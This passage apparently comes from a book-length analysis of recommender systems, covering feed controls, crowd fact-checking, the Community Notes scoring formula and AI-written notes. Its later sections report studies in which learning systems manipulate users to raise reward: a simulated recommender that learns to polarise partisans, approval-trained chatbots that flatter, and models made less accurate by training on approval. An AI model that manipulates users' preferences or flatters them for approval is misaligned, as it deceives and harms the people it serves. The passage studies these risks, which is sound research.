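Meta and X both offer a chronological feed, which lets people turn off the engagement model's ranking completely. The experiments on Facebook and X showed that such a feed can contain more untrustworthy content or more news, depending on the platform. The accounts that post most often also take up most of the space, so people who choose how their feed is ordered may still not like what it shows them.

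The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to provide some choices of this kind. Trattner summarises two of its articles. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order the feed, users must be able to choose between them through a directly accessible setting. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour).

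A feed without profiling can still rank posts by engagement rather than by date. For example, a list of the most-liked posts in the country would not depend on any reader's personal data. Article 38 therefore protects people more from personalised prediction than from a misspecified objective.

A choice of feed is also of little use if the app does not keep it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court issued a preliminary ruling that ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to choose and to preserve that choice for Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal. The order resulted from a private lawsuit rather than from action by the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Act.

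The Commission goes further for minors in its 2025 guidelines, which recommend that they be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it judges whether a platform meets its duties to protect minors. Trattner would like adults' feedback to have lasting effects too, perhaps through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission is still preparing.

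In September 2026, the Australian government was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic ranking opt-in, according to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026). People would have a chronological feed unless they chose otherwise, whereas under the European rule they keep the profiled feed unless they opt out.

Meta and other companies object that users claim to prefer an unranked feed but always engage less when they get one. The drop in engagement is well documented, but it does not show whether people are missing posts they would have liked or no longer watching posts they never wanted. Hutchinson notes that less scrolling is bad for the companies but may be good for society.

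### Are people who ignore the controls content?

Treating inaction as a revealed preference requires assumptions, just as inferring preferences from clicks does. For example, a platform could defend its default ranking by arguing that users who dislike it are free to change it, so if most users don't, they must be reasonably satisfied.

One assumption is that people know the controls exist. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that 44% did not know about the "Not interested" button, which had been there for years. Among those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. So at least for this button, not knowing about it seems to be a major reason people don't use it. Instagram appears to see a similar problem with its own tool. In *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026), Hutchinson reported that in June 2026 the company was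 testing ways to make "Your Algorithm" easier to reach, such as letting users drag down the home screen to open it.

Another assumption is that using a control is worth the effort. Suppose unwanted posts waste ten minutes of a reader's week, and making a request takes her one minute. If the request removes 11% of those posts for three days, it saves her

10 × 0.11 × 3/7 = 0.47 minutes

so she is right not to bother, however much she dislikes the posts. A control that permanently removed 43% of them would save 4.3 minutes every week and repay the effort in less than two days. The same reader, with the same opinion of her feed, would ignore the weak control and use the strong one. Low use may therefore say more about the control than about her.

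People may also have tried a control and given up. In Mozilla's study, more than a third of survey respondents who had tried to change their recommendations said it made no difference. Some users resort to acting on theories about how the algorithm works, for example by liking other things so that posts they dislike will appear less often. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research on this habit, which suggests that people want control but doubt they will get it by asking.

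Still, people who leave a control alone probably don't mind the default very much if the control is well known, takes one tap and plainly works. X's chronological feed nearly fits this description because it has its own tab at the top of the screen. About a quarter of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already using it. That is too many to support the claim that hardly anybody wants an alternative, but it also suggests that most of the others did not strongly want one.

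A platform could test how much the default matters by assigning new users a starting feed at random and telling everyone how to switch. If most people kept the feed they started with, that would be little evidence of what they prefer. If most ended up on the ranked feed whichever one they started with, the companies would have a much better argument than they have now. The platform would still need a default that is safe for people who never open the settings. Trattner says better controls cannot replace a safe default.

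## Using people's judgement of what is true

Deferring to what people want to see is different from deferring to what they believe is true. A reader who wants only accurate news can set every control accordingly and still fill her feed with hoaxes, because she believes them. Another reader may want to see a story he knows is false, because it is funny or because his relatives are sharing it. A recommender could defer perfectly to what people want to see and still spread a lot of false content.

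Deferring to each person's beliefs would not help the first reader either, since she would approve the hoaxes, like the deceived user in the off-switch example. Platforms that rely on people's judgement of truth therefore pool it, hoping that mistakes cancel out. Suppose 25 people each judge a claim correctly with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 85% of the time. But if a convincing hoax lowers each person's chance of being right to 0.4, the majority is right only 15% of the time, and a larger crowd would do worse.

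Pooling also changes whom the platform defers to. If the platform shows a reader less of a story because other people consider it false, it defers to their judgement and overrides what she wants.

### Asking a crowd to rate the news

The simplest approach is to ask people which news sources they trust. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) had two groups of Americans (1,010 and 970 people) rate 60 sources for familiarity and trust. When the two political sides were weighted equally, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

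Facebook had announced a similar plan in 2018 but meant to count only readers who already knew a source, as MIT News pointed out. In the experiments, leaving out people who did not know a source made the crowd's judgements much less accurate. People distrust sources they have never heard of, which usually helps them reject hoax sites but is unfair to new or specialised outlets that get their facts right.

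Ratings of sources also treat everything an outlet publishes alike. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested the harder task of judging single articles. They used 207 articles from a set supplied by Facebook, whose software had chosen them because they were widely shared, concerned politics or health, or looked likely to be false. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans from an online labour market, and each read only the headlines and opening sentences of 20 randomly assigned articles, while three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

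The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. Politically balanced groups of eight laypeople who also saw the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, and groups of 22 reached 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match the professionals.

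This comparison slightly favours the crowd. The average of three fact-checkers contains less random error than any one fact-checker's ratings, so the crowd's ratings tend to correlate more strongly with it. If the three fact-checkers' ratings had equal variance, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, a little below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. That is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, and ten ratings cost roughly $0.90.

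The crowd did best on the clearer cases, where the fact-checkers had been unanimous. Given one true article and one that wasn't, 26 laypeople ranked the true one higher about 90% of the time in these cases, and about 75% of the time when the fact-checkers had disagreed. Individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the group did well.

Allen and colleagues recommend lowering an article's ranking score in proportion to its accuracy rating, instead of sorting articles into true and false. Suppose a crowd gives Post A from the first section 2.8 out of 7 for accuracy and Post B 5.6. Multiplying their 2023 scores by these fractions gives

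Post A: 0.470 × 2.8/7 = **0.188**

Post B: 0.465 × 5.6/7 = **0.372**

If the platform instead added the rating as another term in the sum, enough predicted likes could outweigh a low rating. Li and Gao's threshold gate addresses the same weakness.

These results depend on the researchers choosing who rated what. Inviting raters at random protects the ratings from organised groups, as it does in surveys, but Allen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to systems where volunteers pick what to rate. They also note that Democrats and Republicans are roughly equal in number. In a country with one large majority, falsehoods about a minority could be rated true on average.

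### Asking the person who is about to share

People sometimes share a false headline without considering whether it is true. An accuracy prompt is meant to make them consider this, typically by asking them to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline first. In a 2020 experiment on COVID-19 headlines, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues found that such a prompt nearly tripled *discernment*, the difference between participants' willingness to share true headlines and false ones.

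The tripling sounds more impressive than it was because it started from a very small difference. In *How accurate are accuracy-nudge interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the experiment and found no effect among their first 701 participants. They found a small effect after enlarging the sample to 1,583. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it.

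The larger body of evidence also suggests a real but modest effect. In 2022 Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10%. Someone who would have shared 30 false headlines would share 27. Most of these experiments measured what people said they would share. In one field test, researchers messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to two unreliable sites and asked them to rate a headline. The news sources these users shared over the next day were slightly more reliable on average.

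A prompt can help only people who would recognise the falsehood if they thought about it. Someone who has considered the hoax and believes it will share it anyway. Prompts are useful to a recommender mainly because they improve the data it learns from, since a share made after a moment's thought is a better sign of what the person endorses.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched as Birdwatch in January 2021, is the largest system that relies on users' judgement of misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

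An early version showed a note when at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. An organised group, or simply the larger political side, could push a note past that mark. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating by a formula:

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r̂ is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, where 1 means helpful and 0 not helpful. The general intercept μ reflects how favourable ratings are overall. The rater intercept iᵤ is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note intercept iₙ is the helpfulness that neither the rater's generosity nor shared viewpoint explains, and X uses it as the note's score.

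Nobody tells the software who is left-wing or right-wing. It starts with only the ratings and searches for the values that make the formula's predictions fit them best, by minimising

Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first term is the prediction error. The others penalise large values, and the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints. If a viewpoint and an intercept could explain the same praise equally well, using the viewpoint incurs the smaller penalty. A note therefore gets a high intercept only when people on both sides praise it.

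In this example, two notes each have 20 ratings, 18 of them helpful. The calculation fixes μ at 0.2, every rater's intercept at 0, and every rater's viewpoint at +1 (left) or −1 (right). It also uses an estimate from *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) that the intercept penalty now effectively adds about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note.

| | One-sided note | Cross-party note |
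|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 90% |
| Note viewpoint fₙ | 0.55 | 0 |
| Note intercept iₙ | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Shown (needs at least 0.40) | No | Yes |

Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule. For the one-sided note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.55 = 0.93 from a rater on the left and 0.2 + 0.18 − 0.55 = −0.17 from one on the right. These are close to the actual ratings of 1 and 0, so viewpoint explains most of the praise and the note's intercept stays small. Viewpoint cannot explain the praise for the cross-party note, so that praise raises the note's intercept instead.

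A note with an intercept of −0.08 or less is labelled "not helpful", and a note between the two thresholds is labelled "needs more ratings". X has added other conditions, such as requiring a note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which the one-sided note would also fail. A note's status becomes permanent two weeks after the note is written.

The 2022 version of the software also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, and writers whose notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They keep out careless and malicious people, but they also give contributors a reason to predict what others will say. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examines this conflict between reporting one's own belief and avoiding the penalty for disagreement.

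The penalty on intercepts makes a note's score depend on the number of ratings as well as their content. With ratings in the same proportions, the cross-party note would score only 0.37 after ten ratings and would need about twelve to pass. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that met X's other main conditions and would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. Many never will, because 44% of the older ones got no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

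Even a favourable rating can get a note removed. Suppose the cross-party note has just passed with twelve ratings, and a thirteenth rater, who calls nearly everything helpful, rates it helpful. If the formula predicted 0.7 for this rater, the rating is only 0.3 above the prediction, less than the 0.40 average the note needs. The note's score falls to 0.396 and X takes it down.

### What a note changes, and how late it comes

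Twitter tested notes by showing them to some users at random and hiding them from others. People who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter, also ran a survey in which people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

When the survey asked instead whether the tweet was "accurate", notes made no significant difference. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people call a tweet accurate even when they accept that its facts are wrong, because they think it expresses a larger truth. Accuracy ratings from a crowd may therefore partly measure sympathy with a post's message.

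Later studies of X found larger effects on sharing. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%. But according to research that Laprevotte reviews, notes appeared on average 26 hours after the post, when roughly 80% of the engagement had typically happened, so a note that halved the remaining engagement would prevent only about a tenth of the total.

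X shows about 9% of the Community Notes that people propose, and one study found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any. Some of the unshown notes were rightly left out, so these figures do not measure how many good corrections X withholds.

In July 2026, Musk said that X would send a direct message to people who saw a post before its note appeared (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). This could partly make up for the delay, though only for people who open the message.

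Laprevotte proposes a different rule, under which X would publish a note once its support was at least as strong, and the opposition to it at least as weak, as for several notes already published, with support and opposition judged separately. The note would also have to still qualify after one additional strongly negative rating. Tested on past data covering 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Raters sampled from the contributor population rated these about as highly as the notes that X published but the new rule would have left out. For notes that both rules published, the new rule was typically only 0.9 hours faster, so the proposal would improve coverage more than speed.

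### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that write notes, and human volunteers rate these notes like any others. By September 2026, the number of notes X showed each day had risen by 86%. Most AI notes come from X's own system, the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built and released as open source.

The Community Writer picks posts on which users have asked for a note or questioned a claim. Two versions of X's Grok model search for evidence and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that contributors would probably reject or whose sources don't support them. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42%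 had no proposed note written by a human.

Independent evidence also suggests that AI can write notes that both sides accept. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably than the human notes.

However, neither study shows that the AI notes were more accurate, since both measured success by raters' approval. One of the two Grok models was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. El and Zou's experiments with simulated audiences showed that training on approval can make a model less accurate. That risk may be smaller on X, where the AI writer has to cite sources and some raters look for mistakes. Regular professional checks of a random sample of AI notes would show whether approval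 is becoming a less reliable sign of accuracy.

X describes Community Notes as a system in which users decide, and users do still decide which proposed notes succeed, but X increasingly writes the proposals. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, counts six dominant AI writers, all run by X. Contributors can vote only on corrections that somebody has proposed, so if X's models overlook whole subjects, errors about them could go uncorrected unless other writers propose notes.

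X still misses most election falsehoods despite having more notes. An October 2026 study of false claims about the US midterms found that Community Notes had failed to flag the vast majority, including some that Musk had promoted, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes based on X's algorithm. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It reported 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes and 200 million Americans who had seen a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) objects that such totals do little to measure effectiveness. There was about one note for every 28 contributors.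 According to Laprevotte, Meta has also reported that it publishes only 6% of proposed notes.

Coverage is a better test of Community Notes, and the early results are poor. Mantzarlis found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). Contributors may have corrected posts that the site missed, but they clearly were not doing the same job as its fact-checkers. For the midterms, Mantzarlis found that notes did reach politicians' posts, although some of the notes were not fact-checks (*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, 2026).

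### Organised raters

A few raters can be enough to remove a note. In the worked example, the cross-party note had an intercept of 0.48 after 20 ratings. If five more accounts on the right rate it as not helpful, its intercept falls to 0.399, just below the threshold, although 18 of its 25 ratings are still favourable. This agrees with simulations that Laprevotte reviews, in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

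The Columbia Journalism Review describes a probable case of coordinated rating. A note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about 24 hours later the note had lost its status. The note might have lost its status through ordinary ratings alone, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

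Getting a bad note published requires more preparation, because the note needs support from both sides. Some accounts could first rate notes as their opponents would, until the software places them on the opposing side, and then join their real allies in supporting the bad note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists X's defences against such tactics. X looks for groups of accounts that rate together, tries to predict whether a note's status will flip, and holds back provisionally helpful notes to collect more ratings. Holding notes back also adds to the delay.

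*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces part of the problem to the formula, which gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality after accounting for viewpoint. It proposes estimating each rater's reliability and giving reliable raters more influence, which should also allow decisions from fewer ratings. But the software has no independent record of the truth and has to infer reliability from the ratings themselves, so a rater who is right when most others are wrong could look unreliable.

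Inviting contributors at random to rate particular notes would be a more direct defence. Volunteers currently tend to choose posts by their political opponents. With random invitations, a Telegram channel could mobilise only the subscribers who had been invited.

### When agreement never comes

The one-sided note in the worked example could be true. The formula doesn't take evidence into account, so it treats a partisan smear the same as an accurate correction that only one side accepts. Even among human-written notes with enough ratings for a decision, about four fifths end up as neither helpful nor unhelpful. The system is weakest where a falsehood has become part of a political identity. DiResta's example is the belief that American elections are rigged and that journalists, researchers and fact-checkers are all lying about it. People who believe this have little reason to rate a correction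 as helpful, however good its sources are.

A missing note can itself do harm. Allen and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect", in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. As notes appear on more of the misleading posts, posts without them may look more reassuring.

Both political sides may also share a false belief, such as a national myth or a medical misconception, and a note that repeats it could pass easily. It is hard to say how often this happens. The best-known check is reassuring, since medical reviewers judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But writers can cite an unusually large scientific literature on vaccines, so the figure may be lower for breaking news. A single scale of viewpoints also cannot represent every disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one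 dimension to avoid reading patterns into sparse data. A note could win support from both left and right even if a religious or national minority, spread across both, considers it false.

Community Notes measures whether a correction is acceptable to people who usually disagree. This is useful for deciding which corrections to show everyone, because a correction that half the audience rejects may persuade few of the people who need it. But it is a poor basis for deciding what is true, and a platform would be making that mistake if its ranking treated posts without a note as accurate.

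### Should professionals or platforms decide instead?

Professional fact-checkers can reach a verdict without waiting for a political consensus, but they are few and often slow. During the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check appeared four days after the false narrative. In a survey cited by Allen and colleagues, 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased. The fact-checkers in Allen's study were unanimous on only half the articles, so a single fact-checker's opinion is a weak basis for demoting a post.

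It is less clear that crowds persuade people better than experts do. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, found that crowd and expert fact-checks both reduced confidence in misinformation. But they had only 102 participants in two groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of fact-check.

A platform can act faster than anyone else, and on every post at once. It also has the most to gain from the outcome, which may be why Facebook withdrew its 2020 emergency measures. On X, the owner spreads some of the claims that need correcting. X publishes the ratings and formula behind Community Notes, so outsiders can at least check why a note did or did not appear.

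Volunteers who write notes build on the work of professional fact-checkers, so the two are not really alternatives. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on already documented falsehoods are twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources, and *Community Notes* (2025) examines the same dependence across languages. A company that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore weaken the notes that are supposed to replace them. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta has suggested its remaining work with fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has urged Meta to keep both fact-checking and notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The board warned that notes alone are not enough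 to replace fact-checking and that relying on them could cause harm offline.

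## When recommendations change the judgement they rely on

Surveys, written requests and Community Notes all treat people's judgement as independent of the system that consults it. In the off-switch game, waiting for a person's decision is useful because the decision supplies information the system lacks. If the system has already pushed the person towards one answer, the decision supplies less information, and in the extreme case it only repeats what the system already predicted.

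A *preference shift* is a change that recommendations cause in what a person wants or believes. Many of these changes are welcome, since people use recommenders partly to discover music or subjects they did not know they would like. But a platform cannot tell from ratings and clicks alone whether a person discovered a new taste or was manipulated into it.

### Ratings that drift towards the prediction

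Some film and shopping sites show customers a predicted rating for an item and later ask them to rate it. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review experiments in which they secretly raised or lowered the predicted rating. For each star they added, people's own ratings rose by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale. The effect appeared with films, television shows, songs and jokes. It was present even when people rated something they had just watched, so poor memory cannot be the whole explanation.

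Predicted ratings also affect how much people are willing to pay. In another set of experiments, participants heard a sample of each song and then named the price they would pay, up to 99 cents. An extra star in the predicted rating raised that price by almost 20%.

Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and the site predicts 4. If the effect is proportional to the prediction's error, she gives it 3.35. The site then records an error of 0.65 stars when its real error was 1, so it looks more accurate than it is. If the site displayed its predictions unaltered, it would gradually correct this error. It might predict 3.35 for the next film of this kind, she would rate that one 3.12, and later ratings would approach 3. But if the site added a star to every prediction it displayed, her ratings would settle about 0.54 stars too high, and the site could cite them as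 proof that customers like its films.

Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying predictions. Graphical displays reduced the bias, but none removed it. Lists of recommended items without any ratings caused no discernible bias, so these results apply less to a feed like X's, which does not display its predictions. However, other customers' average ratings biased people about as much as personal predictions did. A post's like count is similar information, though these experiments did not test it. The experiments also mostly measured immediate effects, so it is unclear how long the bias lasts.

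A platform could try to correct the data afterwards. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* proposes adjusting for the system's own predictions when training it on ratings, and reports better recommendations in simulations.

People may also adopt preferences that someone attributes to them. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered the record of preferences participants had just given. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. Instagram's list of a person's supposed interests could conceivably have a similar effect when it is wrong, but the experiment did not involve a recommender.

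### What a system can gain by changing people

Anchoring is a side effect of how people rate things, but a recommender can also have an incentive to change its users. If it is rewarded for predicting clicks, it can increase its reward by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when a learning system starts to use the second method.

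Krueger and colleagues built a small game to test whether a learner that is meant to be short-sighted stays that way. In each round, the learner can defect, which earns it half a point more in that round, or cooperate, which earns it one point more in the next. A short-sighted learner should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, although the reward was unchanged. The second layer compared learners only by their most recent round, but learners that had cooperated in the round before earned one point more in that round, so habitual cooperators tended to be copied.

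A company does something similar when it tests several rankers for months and keeps those with the best retention, even if each ranker optimizes only for the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Putting an article at the top increased a reader's interest in its topic. Readers who liked the top articles came back more often, and others gradually left. The second layer of training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. They had built these shifts into the simulation, and they found that a change in training method can speed them up. They tried moving learners between copies of the site so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small game but not on the news site.

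*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommender systems that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to maximise their total reward over time. Under the paper's definition, a system exploits *user tampering* if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

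In their simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to one person, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes a partisan more likely to click on posts from their own side. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing post adds 5 percentage points to the first figure, up to a limit of 75%. (The 5 points are invented for this example.) Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get

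7 × 0.10 + 23 × 0.75 = 18 clicks

so it pays to spend seven posts on making the user angrier.

The simulated system learned to do this. It first tested what the person liked, then showed a partisan mostly posts from the other side and, in the second half, posts from the partisan's own side. It used the same strategy on partisans who were not in its training data, but not on the centrist, who could not be polarised in this simulation.

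The strategy earned few extra clicks. A crude rule, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned a similar number. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system kept learning to polarise people even though a safer rule did about as well. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by forbidding the strategy, at least in a setting as simple as this one.

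### Penalising unexplained shifts

Before releasing a new recommender, a company could try to predict how it would change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for doing this that uses only records of what people saw and chose.

They first train a neural network on these records to estimate a person's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula turns the estimate into a prediction of the person's next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices. To test a new recommender, they let it pick some items, have the network simulate the person's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. This gives a forecast of how the person's preferences would develop.

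The forecast does not establish whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare it with two baselines that they trust somewhat more. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is what they call *natural* preferences, meaning those the person would develop if a recommender chose items at random. They then train the recommender to maximise

value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

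Suppose a month of ragebait has raised a reader's taste for it from 0.2 to 0.9, whereas random posts would have raised it to 0.3. A ragebait post now scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4. If her taste for local news is 0.6 in all three cases, a local news post scores 1.8. The new objective would therefore choose the local news post over the ragebait that ordinary engagement ranking would choose.

The next table shows their results for simulated users:

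| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system achieved the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by people's original preferences. The penalty reversed this. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term system and 8% lower than with the short-sighted one. The short-sighted system had also changed people's preferences, although its objective did not reward planning to do so.

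These results relied on perfect knowledge of how the simulated people changed. When Carroll and colleagues used the network's forecasts instead, the penalised system did nearly as well. The forecasts also ranked the systems correctly, but overestimated the harmful one's score. A long-term system trained on the forecasts had an estimated total score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. A company could therefore use the method to choose between recommenders, but should not rely on it to measure how much damage one would do.

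Neither initial preferences nor "natural" ones are a neutral baseline. A system that valued only initial preferences would hold back someone who was starting to enjoy jazz. The initial preferences of someone who has used a feed for ten years are also partly the product of earlier rankings, like the accounts that X users still followed after they left the ranked feed. "Natural" preferences are a rough approximation because nobody encounters posts purely at random. The method also requires a formula for how preferences lead to choices, which brings back the identification problem.

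Ignoring preference shifts can even make a safety measure useless. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, point out that standard recommender designs treat viewers' preferences as fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a paper with several authors from Meta, show what can go wrong. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but people who reject its recommendations may find some elsewhere. Let p be the chance that a person accepts a recommendation, h the harmful share of what people choose elsewhere, and λ the weight of a penalty for harm. The platform maximises

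p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh

If h is fixed, the recommendations with the highest p rank first whatever the penalty. A company could therefore add a large penalty for harm and still only be maximising clicks.

Now suppose recommendations change tastes. Mild films have a p of 0.6 and leave h at 0.10, so 4% of choices are harmful. Violent but permitted films have a p of 0.7 but raise h to 0.20, so 6% of choices are harmful. The penalty can then affect the ranking, provided the platform accounts for the change in taste.

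### Has this happened on a real platform?

All these demonstrations of an incentive to change people come from simulations, although Chee and colleagues started theirs from real film data. Facebook (2021) described a theoretical model in which people drift slightly towards what a feed shows them and the feed amplifies the drift. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative or unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

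Deployed recommenders can change people's opinions. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching to X's ranked feed moved users towards conservative positions. But the result does not show that X's system chose posts because of their effect on users' opinions. To establish that, someone would have to compare the system with one trained as if posts had no such effect, and only the company could train both.

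The same incentive can arise in chatbots. Krueger and colleagues warned that any system trained on human feedback might improve its results by changing what people prefer. A chatbot could also just flatter them. If 80% of users approve when a chatbot praises their business plan and 60% approve when it lists the plan's faults, training on approval favours praise. The deception in El and Zou's 2025 experiments fits this pattern, but they measured what the models wrote, not whether real people's preferences changed.

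### Clicks as messages

Users also try to influence what the system recommends. Someone may skip a song she likes because she fears that the service will then play little else. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argue in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that this behaviour undermines the common assumption in machine learning that a person's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it.

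Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a viewer now, but she expects that watching it will lead to more cat videos and make each of her next ten recommendations worse by 0.2. The total later loss would be 2, so she skips the video, and the platform records a dislike. If the platform then gave single views less weight, so that she expected a loss of only 0.05 per recommendation, or 0.5 in total, she would watch. Her behaviour would change although her taste had not. Data collected under the old algorithm would therefore mislead engineers designing the new one.

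Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt their behaviour to influence what a system recommends. They built a music player and analysed how 657 participants used it. All participants heard randomly chosen songs. Before a five-minute session, one group was told that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. The second group also used these buttons less than people who had been told nothing, which suggests that people normally press them partly to inform the system.

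The researchers also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the system.

If people press buttons to improve later recommendations, a hint about which buttons count should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. The researchers were surprised to find no clear sign of this. Some participants may just have followed the hint, but that cannot easily explain why people told about listening time pressed fewer buttons.

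In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do such things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

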